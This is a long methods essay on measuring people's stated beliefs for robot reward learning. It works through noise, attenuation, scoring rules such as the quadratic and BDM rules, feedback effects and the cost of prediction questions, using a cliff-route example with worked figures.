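The conjunction fallacy is one challenge to this theory, and the proposal that people simulate only part of a scene is a reply to it. In *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics*, Ludwin-Peery and colleagues object more broadly. They identify three commitments that any simulation theory must make and argue that these don't fit what psychologists know about the rest of human thought.

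The choice of towers may also have favoured the theory. Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum (2023) point out that experiments of this kind typically use arrangements so complex that simple rules are hard to apply. They propose that people use both simulation and rules to get a good enough answer with as little effort as possible.

Later evidence supports a mixture of this kind. In *A Simulation-Heuristics Dual-Process Model for Intuitive Physics* by Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), people predicted the angle at which marbles would pour out of a container. Simulation matched their answers in the simpler cases, but a linear rule fitted better when a simulation would have taken too long.

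But some errors that seem to come from following a rule may be noise. *Reconciling Intuitive Physics and Newtonian Mechanics for Colliding Objects* (Sanborn, Mansinghka and Griffiths, 2013) examined judgements of which of two colliding objects is heavier, and found that errors psychologists had taken as strong evidence of rules fit correct physics combined with imprecise vision. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) still models people as simulating a noisy version of Newton's physics, but assumes they add an obstacle to the simulation only when the imagined ball comes near it.

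This dispute affects what a researcher gets by averaging answers. The average of many answers should approach the belief behind the simulations if people simulate with noise, but if they use a rule, it approaches whatever the rule gives. That average is still useful if the same rule guides people's choices. But a person might use a rule to answer "Will the robot get home by evening?" and a quick simulation to decide whether to stop it now, so questions about the next second or two are probably safer.

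### What noise does to the learned reward

Suppose the person at the cliff believes the risk is 0.2 but reports 0.1 or 0.3 equally often. Their answers average out to their belief, but dividing 12 steps by each answer gives a loss of 120 or 40. The average is 80, when the correct figure is 60, because the low answer raises the estimate by 60 steps and the high answer lowers it by only 20. This error shrinks quickly as the answers get closer to the belief. Reports of 0.18 and 0.22 give an average of 60.6.

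A researcher with answers from many people would more likely plot their switching points against their stated risks and fit a line. If everybody minds a fall equally, the slope should be the loss. Noise in the stated risks makes the slope too shallow, which statisticians call attenuation:

expected slope = true slope × Vb / (Vb + Ve),

where Vb is the variance of people's beliefs and Ve is the variance of the answer noise. If the two are equal, the estimated effect is half the real one. The formula assumes that the errors in the answers are unrelated to people's beliefs and switching points.

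Here are four people who all have a loss of 60 steps. Both variances are 0.01.

| Person | Believed risk | Stated risk | Switches at | Switching point ÷ stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.2 | 0.1 | 12 steps | 120 steps |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.3 | 12 steps | 40 steps |
| Cleo | 0.4 | 0.3 | 24 steps | 80 steps |
| Dev | 0.4 | 0.5 | 24 steps | 48 steps |

The correct loss is 60 steps, but the average of the last column is 72 and the slope of the best-fitting line is only 30. Depending on the calculation, the same noisy answers can make people seem to mind a fall more than they do, or half as much as they do. Dividing the average switching point by the average stated risk gives the correct value, 18 / 0.3 = 60. But this doesn't show how individuals differ, and it works here because the errors cancel and all four people have the same loss.

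Adding control variables can make attenuation worse. If a control accounts for half the variance in people's beliefs, it leaves 0.005 of real variance and all 0.01 of the noise, and the slope falls to a third of its true value. The controls for earlier ratings and routes in Shaheen and colleagues' study may have worsened the attenuation from noisy ratings in the same way.

### Asking the same person again

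If each answer has its own independent error, averaging two answers halves the noise variance. For the person who says 0.1 or 0.3, this averaging lowers the mean estimate from 80 steps to 70. For the four people in the table, we would expect a slope of 40 if we averaged two answers from each person and 48 if we averaged four.

Errors in a person's repeated answers aren't fully independent, however. Vul and Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people to guess percentages, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, and then asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either one. But a second guess made right away helped only about a tenth as much as a guess from somebody else, and one made three weeks later helped about a third as much.

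This result is less discouraging for measuring beliefs, because Vul and Pashler measured accuracy about the world. A second guess adds little accuracy partly because both guesses share the person's misconceptions. A reward-learning system needs to measure those misconceptions, so it can't replace the second guess with another person's. The improvement after three weeks is more of a concern, because it suggests that people who answer again immediately partly repeat their first answer, including its random error. If half the noise variance is common to all of a person's answers, the slope in our example will never rise above 40, however many times we ask.

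Waiting three weeks isn't practical in most studies, and people's beliefs might change in the meantime. Disguising the repeat is easier. Ludwin-Peery et al. showed the same scenes twice, with other scenes in between, and flipped half of the repeats left to right. None of the 60 people mentioned the repeats until the researchers told them, and even then only seven claimed to have noticed. A robot study could do the same with recordings of a cliff.

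### Using one answer to correct another

Two answers can do more than improve an average. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, recommend measuring the same thing twice and using each measurement as an instrument for the other. An instrument is a variable that is related to the real value of a predictor but not to the error in measuring it. The estimate is

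loss = covariance of switching point and second answer / covariance of first and second answers.

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. The switching point and the second answer vary together only because both depend on the belief, so their covariance is L × Vb, or 0.6 in our example. If the errors are independent, the two answers also vary together only because of the belief, so their covariance is Vb, or 0.01. Dividing the first covariance by the second gives L, which is 60. Neither covariance includes the noise variance, so we don't need to know it.

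Gillen and his co-authors used data from students at the California Institute of Technology to show how much correcting for noise can change a conclusion. Men were more willing than women to enter a competition, even after the researchers controlled for attitudes to risk and overconfidence in the usual way. Once the researchers corrected those controls for noise, the controls could account for the difference.

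The method fails if the errors in the two answers aren't independent. If half the noise variance is common to both answers, their covariance is 0.015 and the estimated loss is 40. The method also can't detect a habit that affects every answer the same way. If everybody reports half the risk they act on, the estimate is 120, whether or not there is any noise. Finally, the method only works if people's beliefs differ. If everyone thinks the risk is about 0.2, the covariance of the two answers is close to zero, and dividing by it can give almost any loss.

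### Pooling across people

When we know roughly how noisy the answers are, we can also move each one towards the group average. The best simple estimate of a person's belief is

group average + Vb / (Vb + Ve) × (answer − group average).

In the table, the group average is 0.3 and the fraction is one half. Ana's answer of 0.1 becomes 0.2, Ben's and Cleo's stay at 0.3, and Dev's 0.5 becomes 0.4. Dividing the switching points by these numbers gives losses of 60, 40, 80 and 60. Their average is 60, and the slope of the line is now also 60.

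Pooling hides some of the differences between people that we wanted to measure. Someone who really believes the risk is 0.9 will look like someone who believes 0.6. Pooling also works poorly when beliefs come in distinct types. In Kaiser and colleagues' spiral-tube experiment, some students drew straight paths and others drew curved ones. An average of the two describes almost nobody, so it would be better to estimate which type each person belongs to.

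### Answers of 0, 50 and 100, and how sure people are

To allow for people who say 50 in 100 because they have no idea, let q be the proportion of people who do this:

P(says 50 | belief) = q + (1 − q) × P(says 50 | belief, and they have an estimate).

Let q be the share of people who answer 50 because they have no estimate. Suppose the others answer 50 about 40% of the time if they believe the probability is 0.5, and 1% of the time if they believe it is 0.2. If we ignore q, an answer of 50 favours a belief of 0.5 over 0.2 by 40 to 1. If q is 0.2, the probabilities of answering 50 become 0.52 and 0.208, and the answer favours 0.5 by only 2.5 to 1. Asking "Do you think it's about even, or are you unsure?" as a follow-up would help estimate q.

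We can't divide by an answer of 0, but we can treat it as a range. Someone who rounds to the nearest 1 in 100 and says 0 believes the risk is below 0.5 in 100, so the loss is above 2,400 steps. If they round to the nearest 5, we know only that the loss is above 480 steps. Rounding matters less for an answer of 100. Even if the person rounds to the nearest 5, the loss is between 12 and about 12.3 steps, provided they mean their answer.

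For other answers, the researcher can ask how sure people are. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025) showed students a grid of 100 black and white squares and asked for the probability that a randomly chosen square was white. Students could then try to win $3 either by betting that their answer was within three percentage points of the truth or by taking a lottery with a known chance of winning. A student who prefers the lottery only when its chance of winning is above 50% seems to think their answer has a 50% chance of being that close.

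If a person's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, a switch at 50% implies a standard deviation of about 4.4 percentage points, and a switch at 10% implies about 24 points. A model that used these figures would give the first answer nearly 30 times as much weight as the second.

Students were more confident when they had up to 30 seconds to look at the grid than when it flashed up for a quarter of a second, so confidence seems to reflect how much people know. But all of them did the quick version first, so practice may have contributed. Chan and colleagues also found that students were overconfident about their ability to revise a probability after new evidence, and a model that weighted answers by confidence would give those answers too much weight.

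Confidence also differs from answer noise. Someone can be very unsure of the true risk and still act on 0.2 and say 0.2 every time. Before giving unsure people less weight, a researcher should check whether their answers vary more when they see the question again. Unsure people's answers may also be biased in one direction. Chan and colleagues cite work by Enke and Graeber, who argue that people move towards a default answer when they are uncertain, much as Smith and Vul's players moved the paddle towards the middle. If somebody who acts on a risk of 1 in 100 says 10 in 100 for this reason, the estimated loss falls from 1,200 steps to 120.

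### Letting the choices expose a bad answer

A joint likelihood for answers and choices can use all of these corrections at once and use the choices to find answers that don't fit. Suppose a person switches at 12, 30 and 6 steps beside three different cliffs and says that 20, 5 and 10 trips in 100 would end in a fall. The first and third answers each imply a loss of 60 steps from a fall, but the second implies 600.

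If the model assumes normal noise, the odd answer pulls the estimate away from 60. If it allows for an occasional slip, the estimate can still be 60, which implies that the person thinks the second cliff has a 50 in 100 chance of a fall. They may have left out a zero when answering, so the researcher could ask about that cliff again.

If the model allows for too much noise, any answer can be counted as a slip. The answers then no longer limit p, and the choices can again fit any loss. Repeating questions helps here too, because it lets us estimate the noise without relying on the choices.

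### How errors in the human model carry over

All of these corrections depend on a model of how people choose and answer, and the model will never be exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan show that small biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if the biases are designed to do damage. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so improving the model reduces the worst-case error in the reward.

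The cliff isn't one of their examples, but both cases can arise there. If p is the risk a person acts on and p̂ is our estimate of it, the error in the loss is

12 × |p̂ − p| / (p × p̂).

The error in the loss has no upper limit when p̂ can be arbitrarily close to zero. If both numbers are at least 0.1, the error in the loss is at most 1,200 times the error in the belief, so an error of 1 percentage point in the belief changes the loss by at most 12 steps. This is another reason to be more careful with rare dangers than with common ones.

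The kind of error matters as well as its size. Skalse and Abate report that the noisily rational model is robust to at least moderate errors in how people's behaviour depends on their preferences, while a model that assumes perfect choices is highly sensitive to them. Neither model is robust to wrong assumptions about how actions lead to outcomes. A researcher with limited time should therefore probably worry more about a consistent error in people's stated beliefs than about the exact shape of the random noise in their choices.

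*Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference that used the correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with inference that assumed noisy rationality, which treats consistent errors as noise. Using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the differences between kinds of irrationality did. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because they don't see a better one further away. A system that assumes noisy rationality infers that the distant reward can't be much better. More recordings of the same walk would only strengthen that inference, but asking "What will you find if you go the other way?" could show that the person hadn't looked that far.

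## Whether paying for accurate predictions improves the answers

People who get nothing for a good answer may give a careless one, or one that makes them look good. Economists often try to prevent this by paying people according to how well their predictions turn out. The formula for the payment is called a scoring rule, and the most obvious formula fails. Suppose we pay the person at the cliff $10 multiplied by the probability they gave to whatever happened. If they believe the chance of a fall is 0.2 and say q, they expect

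10 × [0.2q + 0.8(1 − q)] = 8 − 6q dollars.

They do best by saying 0, and we can't divide 12 steps by 0.

### The quadratic rule

The quadratic scoring rule bases the penalty on the square of the error. Someone who says q scores

1 − (1 − q)² if the robot falls, and

1 − q² if it doesn't.

If they believe the chance of a fall is p, their expected score is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

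Only the last term depends on q. It is zero when q = p and lowers the expected score otherwise, so people get the highest expected score by answering honestly, whatever they believe.

This works for people who care only about the average payment. If each point is worth $10, someone who says 0.2 gets $9.60 after a safe trip and $3.60 after a fall, while someone who says 0.5 gets $7.50 either way. A person who dislikes risk may therefore answer closer to 0.5 to make the payment more even. If the value of money to them grows with its square root, they do best by saying about 0.26 instead of 0.2, which lowers the estimated loss from 60 steps to 46.

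The binarised version, which Hossain and Okui popularised in 2013, uses the score as the chance of winning a fixed prize. An answer of 0.2 gives a 96% chance of winning $10 after a safe trip and a 36% chance after a fall. Someone who believes the chance of a fall is 0.2 would therefore expect an 84% chance of winning overall. Because the person ends up with either $10 or nothing, both cautious and adventurous people should want the highest overall chance of winning.

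The incentive is weak, however. Someone who believes 0.2 and says 0.3 lowers their chance of winning by 0.1², or 0.01. That costs them 10 cents on average, but it lowers our estimate of the loss from 60 steps to 40. The problem is worse for rare dangers, because the rule penalises absolute error and our estimate depends on proportional error. Someone who believes 0.01 and says 0.1 gives up about 8 cents on average, but our estimate drops from 1,200 steps to 120.

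### Paying for a predicted position

When people predict where something will land, how they are paid also determines which part of their belief they should report. Suppose a ball is rolling down a board towards a peg. Someone thinks there is a 60% chance that it will pass to the left of the peg and land 10 to 30 centimetres from it, with every point in that range equally likely, and a 40% chance that it will pass to the right and land 10 centimetres away.

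| Payment | What it elicits | Best answer for this person |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty that grows with the squared distance from the landing point | The mean | 8 cm to the left |
| A penalty that grows with the distance | The median | About 13 cm to the left |
| A prize for being within 2 cm | The most likely spot | 10 cm to the right |

With a squared penalty, the best answer is the mean, because the expected penalty is the variance of the landing point plus the squared distance between the answer and the mean. With a plain distance penalty, the best answer is the median. Moving the answer a centimetre to the right lowers the penalty if the ball lands further right and raises it if the ball lands further left, and at the median the two are equally likely. With a prize for a near hit, the spot on the right wins 40% of the time, and no answer on the left wins more than 12% of the time.

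This person doesn't think the ball can land 8 centimetres to the left, and the near-hit answer doesn't show that they expect it to go left. It would be better to ask how likely the ball is to pass on each side, and then where it will land in each case.

The same problem affects counts. The review *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha, 2021) favours simple payments, such as a fixed prize for guessing a number exactly or nearly. Suppose the prize is for guessing exactly how many of the next 100 trips will end in a fall. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 does best by saying 10, the most likely count, because the number of falls varies less when the risk is 0.1. We would calculate a loss of 120 steps from that answer, but this person should act on the average risk of 0.2, which gives a loss of 60. *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* (Healy) recommends asking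 for the probability of a single event instead, because a belief about a frequency is a whole distribution and the researcher has to decide whether to elicit its mean, median or mode.

### When people see how the payment works

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that explaining the binarised rule in detail discouraged honesty, which the rule should encourage. They told students the chance that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, such as 8 in 10, then asked how likely the red urn was. The students only had to repeat the number. They did this in ten rounds and could win $8 under the binarised rule. All were told that an honest answer gave them the best chance of winning, but groups of about 60 students differed in what else they learned about the payment. In the table, a false report is any answer other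 than the number they were given.

| What students learned about the payment | False reports, all rounds | When the chance was 50% | When it was 20, 30, 70 or 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact chance of winning for any answer | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| A short description of the method, without those figures | 24.5% | 19.6% | 27.8% |
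| Only that honesty gives the best chance | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Students who saw the exact chances tended to move their answers towards 50%. Lowering an answer from 80% to 70% reduces the chance of winning by 5 percentage points if the urn is red, but raises it by 15 if the urn is blue. That can look worthwhile to someone who forgets that blue is only a quarter as likely as red. One student said they stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of the prize anyway. The calculator reduced the false reports but didn't eliminate them, so the difficulty of combining the two chances was only part of the problem.

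In a separate test, 162 people made no prediction and only chose among the pairs of lottery tickets that the rule offers. Most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning.

In the cliff example, this pull towards the middle would make people seem to mind a fall less than they do. Danz and colleagues fitted a simple model in which reports moved about 29% of the way to the middle when the true chance was 20% or 80%. At that rate, someone who believed the chance was 0.2 would answer about 0.29, and the estimated loss would be 42 steps.

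Their experiment on gender and competition shows the same kind of error when people report beliefs they formed themselves. Students solved sums, chose between a fixed rate per answer and a tournament, and estimated their chance of coming first. Among students who did not see the exact chances of winning the prediction prize, women rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points lower than men who had performed equally well. Accounting for these beliefs reduced the gender gap in tournament entry from 26 points to 15. Among students who did see the chances, the gap in stated beliefs was only 4 points and not significant, and accounting for beliefs moved the gap in entry from 36 points to 38. A researcher with only the second set of answers would wrongly attribute the whole gap in entry to something other than confidence, such as a dislike of competing. The two groups had only 74 and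 68 students, but the gap in stated beliefs differed in the direction expected if seeing the chances pulled answers towards the middle.

Other payments have similar problems. Danz and colleagues ran an online version of the urn task with the ordinary quadratic rule. When the correct answer wasn't 50%, 39.2% of reports were false if students knew the payments, and 25.6% if they didn't. Sun (2022) reports in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility* that false answers also increased when people learned the details of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) mechanism.

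Under BDM, the person states the chance of a fall and a computer draws a random percentage. If the draw is higher than their answer, they get a lottery ticket with the drawn chance of winning a prize. If it is lower, they win the same prize only if the robot falls. Suppose someone believes the chance is 20% but says 30%. If the draw is 25%, they have to bet on a fall, which they think is 20% likely, when an honest answer would have given them a ticket with a 25% chance of winning. The incentive is even weaker than under the binarised rule, since this exaggeration lowers their overall chance of winning by only half a percentage point.

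Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review many such tests in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage honest answers.

### Paid answers against unpaid ones

Everybody in the urn experiment could win the prize, so the experiment compares ways of describing a payment and doesn't show whether paying is better than not paying. The evidence on this is mixed. Danz and colleagues cite three studies in which paid answers did better than unpaid ones: Gächter and Renner (2010), Wang (2011), and Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015). Charness and colleagues review comparisons of different methods and find that unpaid questions seem to do as well as questions with the more complicated payments. They suspect that a simple prize would do better than either, but they found very few studies that had tested this.

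Unpaid questions also did better in a newer comparison. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, tested the binarised rule, BDM and unpaid questions with people online. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from their research network, participants took longer with both payment methods and found them harder. Neither method made answers more accurate on average, and the binarised rule produced systematically larger errors than unpaid questions. People who were good with numbers made fewer errors under BDM, but not under the binarised rule.

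In that study, as with the urns, the researchers supplied the probabilities. Payment may help more when people have to work out an answer, as when predicting a robot's path, because they could easily answer an unpaid question without thinking.

But making people think harder doesn't always help a reward-learning system. Charness and colleagues credit a reviewer with asking whether the researcher wants the most accurate report of the truth or the belief the person really holds, which may matter more for explaining that person's past choices. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's players already seemed to think harder when stating beliefs than when choosing actions, and paying only for the predictions could widen that difference.

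I therefore expect a flat fee and a clear question to be the better default for most studies of robots, but a researcher could test this with the wheel experiment. Paying for accuracy would be worthwhile if people paid this way gave answers closer to the odds at which they matched the wheel to the cliff, even if their answers were no closer to the true risk.

### People with a stake in the outcome

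Even the binarised rule assumes that a prize is worth the same to the person whatever happens. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, points out that this often fails when people care about the event they are predicting. Suppose the person at the cliff owns the robot, and needs money more after a fall because they have to replace it. If the prize is worth w times as much to them after a fall as after a safe trip, their best answer is

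q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With p at 0.2 and w at 2, they should say about 0.33, and we would calculate a loss of 36 steps instead of 60. The joint likelihood for answers and choices assumes that answers don't depend on what the person wants, but here the payment makes them depend on it. Hired raters who will never own the robot have less at stake, though they may still want to seem loyal to it or confident in their own judgement.

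Tsakas proposes an extra question that shows which way a person has misreported. It requires some action that everyone knows would make the event more likely, such as wetting the path. After giving their answer, the person chooses between two coin tosses:

- On heads they get the prize and the researcher wets the path, and on tails neither happens.
- On heads they get the prize only, and on tails the researcher only wets the path.

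Someone who values the prize more after a fall will want to win it when the path is wet, so they will choose the first toss. That choice shows that they overstated the risk, while choosing the second shows that they understated it and being indifferent shows that they were honest. The method doesn't measure the size of the error, so we can use it to detect that an estimate of 36 steps is misstated, but not to correct it to 60.

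### When payment for a prediction changes the choice

Suppose the person first chooses a route for the robot and then can win a $10 prize, under the binarised rule, for predicting whether it will fall on that route. If they choose the detour, they can say 0 and win for certain. If they choose the edge, their best chance of winning is 84%, so the detour is worth an extra $1.60 on average. If they value a step at 20 cents, they will accept a detour of up to 20 steps instead of 12. The system will then calculate the loss from a fall as 20 / 0.2 = 100 steps, which is too high because the person accepted eight of the 20 steps to make the prediction easier, not to avoid a fall.

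Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, ask when a researcher can avoid this. They require that, whatever the person believes, only the honest answer maximises their expected payment, and adding the question doesn't change the best actions in the original task.

Let u(a; θ) be what action a pays if the world is in state θ, and let the question ask for the expected value of some quantity X(a; θ). Their main result is that such a payment exists for any task if

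X(a; θ) = u(a; θ) + d(θ),

where d can depend on the state but not on the action. Rescaling the question, even differently for each action, doesn't change this. A researcher can therefore pay people to say how much they expect to earn, or how much they would give to swap their choice for whatever turns out to be best. In many tasks there is no suitable payment for the common question "How likely is it that you chose the best action?"

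The payments they construct are variants of BDM, which gives people less reason than the binarised rule does to answer wrongly on purpose. Suppose someone taking a quiz thinks their best answer has a 50% chance of being right and knows that another answer is wrong. If the binarised rule pays them for predicting whether they are right, they have a 75% chance of winning the prediction prize if they give their best answer, and a 100% chance if they deliberately give the wrong one. Under BDM, the chances are 62.5% and 50%, so trying to get the question right also helps them win the prediction prize.

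Whether other questions can work depends on which actions are adjacent. Two actions are adjacent if some belief makes them equally good and better than all the others. In a multiple-choice question, every pair of answers is adjacent, so only questions that fit the formula work. If the actions form a line, as when people guess a number and lose more the further off they are, the question only has to fit the formula for each neighbouring pair, and the scaling can change from pair to pair. In a test with several parts, the question has to fit some weighted sum of the scores. A researcher can therefore pay for a prediction of how much someone's score will improve from one part to the next, but not for a prediction of their chance of scoring above a cutoff.

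In reward learning, u includes the preferences we are trying to learn, so we usually can't check whether a question fits. It is safer to ask about the edge regardless of which route the person chose, and to settle the payment with a simulated trip along it. The choice of route then doesn't affect how easy the prediction is. Bellemare and colleagues' ultimatum game had the same advantage, because proposers stated beliefs about all eight offers.

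People might still use one payment to insure against the other. A player who loses money when the robot falls could overstate the risk so that the prediction pays more after a fall. Charness and colleagues review mixed evidence on this hedging. Some experiments found no sign of it, but in another, people who bet more on an event also gave more biased probabilities for it. Paying for either the choice or the prediction, selected at random, removes most of the reason to hedge. It doesn't solve Pęski and Stewart's problem, because people asked about the route they chose still have a reason to choose one that is easy to predict.

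### Keeping the outcome back

To pay someone for an accurate prediction, we have to find out what happened, and if we tell them, they learn about the true dynamics. Suppose someone's belief of 0.2 is about as firm as if they had seen one fall in five trips. After they watch 20 safe trips, that becomes one fall in 25, and their belief drops to 0.04. If their loss is 60 steps, they now switch at 2.4 steps. A researcher who divides 2.4 by their original answer of 0.2 will get a loss of 12 steps, a fifth of the correct figure.

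Charness and colleagues advise researchers not to reveal results until they have finished asking for beliefs. If further choices or ratings follow, researchers should withhold the results until those are finished too. Chan and colleagues gave students no feedback during their grid experiment and waited until the end to draw the outcomes that determined payment.

Announcing who won a prize can also reveal information about the outcome. Under the binarised rule, someone who honestly reports a 20% chance that the robot will fall, and then doesn't win, should conclude there is an 80% chance it fell.

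Feedback about the payments can also make later answers less truthful. Danz and colleagues studied another group of 60 students who at first knew only that honest answers gave them the best chance of winning. After each round, the students saw the chance of winning that their answers had given them. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

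## What prediction questions cost when added to preference collection

Answering prediction questions takes time people could spend on comparisons. Suppose each person in a study makes 200 comparisons at 20 seconds each, which takes 67 minutes. Adding 20 prediction questions at 15 seconds each takes 5 minutes, enough for 15 more comparisons. At $15 an hour, the comparisons cost $16.67 per person and the predictions cost $1.25.

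At the cliff, those 15 comparisons would make our estimate of the switching point only slightly more precise, and they wouldn't help us tell a loss of 60 steps from a loss of 1,200.

### Measured times and pay

Twenty seconds per comparison is realistic for simple material. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), median times for comparing two paintings were 21 to 28 seconds. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, paid $3.75 for a session with 50 comparisons of short routes on a grid. They aimed to pay $15 an hour, so the session probably took about 15 minutes including instructions, or at most 18 seconds per comparison.

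Other comparisons take much longer. People took an average of about 57 seconds to judge each chatbot conversation in *PersonaJudge* (2026), and 148 seconds for a pair of charts in *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026), where they also rated each chart separately. Comparing answers about very long videos took 7 to 11 minutes in *PlaylistEval* (2026), or about $1 to $1.50 per comparison at the average pay of $8.23 an hour. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a range of 10 seconds to 5 minutes, and 10 to 70 cents, for each pair of chatbot responses.

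Asking for predictions replaces fewer comparisons when each comparison takes longer. Five minutes of prediction questions take as long as 15 comparisons at 20 seconds each, about five at 57 seconds, or two at 148 seconds. Robot studies often use short clips, so they would lose more comparisons, and their sessions can also be short. In *PAWS* (2026), for example, each of ten people made 50 comparisons for each robot task. At 20 seconds per comparison, adding twenty predictions to 50 comparisons would lengthen the session by 30%, and adding four would lengthen it by 6%.

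The figure of 15 seconds per prediction is a guess. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated 274 short clips in a session of about an hour, so watching and rating each clip took at most about 13 seconds on average. Predicting a count or clicking on a point may take about as long, but drawing a path or distributing 100 tokens will probably take longer.

An extra task can also add less or more time than expected. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people marked passages they liked or disliked in two chatbot responses, gave reasons, and then chose the better response. This took 455 seconds, compared with 419 seconds for the choice alone. On average, people marked about ten passages and ticked about 40 boxes per pair. They can't have done that in 36 seconds, so the marking must have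 replaced some of the thinking they would otherwise have done to choose. In *PersonaJudge*, by contrast, people took about five times as long to explain their reasoning aloud afterwards as to make the judgement itself.

A prediction question could also save some thinking time, because people comparing two routes may already be wondering whether the robot will fall. But if the question replaces part of their thinking, it may change which route they choose.

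### Fatigue, exclusions and interface work

*The urban right to AI* (2026) describes a project in which people compared pairs of images on six criteria. Seeing all six at once tired them, so the researchers showed only three per comparison. Adding prediction questions could also tire people and make their later comparisons less reliable.

In sessions averaging only 25 minutes, Shaheen and colleagues found that people who saw icy maps gave feedback about 0.17 standard deviations less cautious in their third game than in their first. On the dry-grass maps, the order of the games made no significant difference. People may have grown tired or learned from the earlier games. The effect of the warning, or of rating the risk just before the first game, may also have worn off.

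Researchers often lose more money by excluding participants than they would spend on a few prediction questions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues dropped 33 of 60 people from one experiment because they failed a comprehension survey or chose a route with the worst possible ending. Paying all 60 people $3.75 each cost $225, or $8.33 for each of the 27 people kept. By contrast, *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), a robot study that paid $12 an hour, excluded only 5 of 106 people, all for taking too long.

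The comprehension survey in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' study already included prediction questions, such as "What happens when you run into a house?" People got full marks for answering that the vehicle uses fuel and doesn't move. The study dropped people with low scores, which made sense because it was testing whether people could apply a reward function they had been taught. In a study of what people themselves want, the same rule would remove many people whose false beliefs the researcher needs to know about. Researchers who already run such a survey could keep the wrong answers and use them as stated beliefs without making the survey longer. They would still need to tell false beliefs from inattention, for example by repeating a question.

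Interface work is a fixed cost. If a tool for drawing paths takes $2,000 of a programmer's time, it adds $10 per person in a study of 200 people, eight times the $1.25 each person is paid for predictions. A box for typing a number costs almost nothing to build.

### What an answer is worth

We can decide whether a question is worth asking by calculating how much it improves the robot's decisions. Suppose everyone switches at 12 steps beside the cliff, but half of them believe the chance of a fall is 0.01 and half believe it is 0.2. The true chance is 0.01, and today's detour adds 3 steps.

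People who believe the probability is 0.01 have a loss of 1,200 steps, and those who believe it is 0.2 have a loss of 60. The actual probability is 0.01, so the first group loses an average of 0.01 × 1,200 = 12 steps to the edge, and the second loses 0.01 × 60 = 0.6. The robot can't tell the two groups apart from their choices.

| | Edge | Detour | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who believes 0.01 | 12 steps | 3 steps | Detour |
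| Person who believes 0.2 | 0.6 steps | 3 steps | Edge |
| Average over both groups | 6.3 steps | 3 steps | Detour |

If the robot has to treat everybody the same way, it should take the detour, for a loss of 3 steps. If it asks first and gets a truthful answer, it can take the detour for the first group and the edge for the second. The average loss is then (3 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.8 steps, so the answer reduces the loss by an average of 1.2 steps per trip.

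A 15-second question costs about 6 cents at $15 an hour. If the robot makes 100 trips for the person, the answer saves an average of 120 steps in total, so the question pays for itself if saving a step is worth more than about a twentieth of a cent.

The gain from asking depends on how many steps the detour adds. If it adds less than 0.6 steps, the detour is the best route for everybody, and if it adds more than 12, the edge is. In both cases the answer can't change what the robot does, so it is worth nothing. The answer is worth most, 2.85 steps, when the detour adds 6.3 steps, because the two routes are then equally good on average and the robot has no good way to choose without asking.

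### How noise reduces the gain

Now suppose people sometimes give the wrong answer. To keep things simple, they say either 1 in 100 or 20 in 100, and a proportion e of each group gives the other group's answer. A robot that follows the answers has an average cost of

½[(1 − e) × 3 + e × 12] + ½[(1 − e) × 0.6 + e × 3] = 1.8 + 5.7e.

The gain is therefore 1.2 − 5.7e, which reaches zero when about 21% of the answers are wrong.

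| Wrong answers | Average cost if the robot follows the answers | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 steps | 1.20 steps |
| 5% | 2.09 steps | 0.92 steps |
| 10% | 2.37 steps | 0.63 steps |
| 20% | 2.94 steps | 0.06 steps |
| 30% | 3.51 steps | None, because the robot should ignore the answers and take the detour |

The two kinds of mistake aren't equally serious. If someone who believes 0.01 says 20 in 100, the robot takes the edge and the loss rises from 3 steps to 12. If someone who believes 0.2 says 1 in 100, the robot takes an unnecessary detour and the loss rises from 0.6 steps to 3. So it makes sense to double-check only the answers that would send the robot along the edge.

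Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and we ask again whenever somebody says 20 in 100. The robot takes the edge only if they say it twice. If the errors are independent, the robot takes the edge for only 4% of the people who believe the probability is 0.01, but it makes an unnecessary detour for 36% of those who believe it is 0.2. The gain rises from 0.06 steps to about 0.59, and only half the people answer a second question. The improvement will be smaller in practice, because people partly repeat their earlier errors.

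### Whom to ask, and about what

The costs below for several designs cover only participants' pay, assuming 200 people, $15 an hour and 15 seconds per question.

| Design | Total extra time | Extra pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone all 20 questions | 1,000 minutes | $250 |
| Ask a random fifth of the people all 20 | 200 minutes | $50 |
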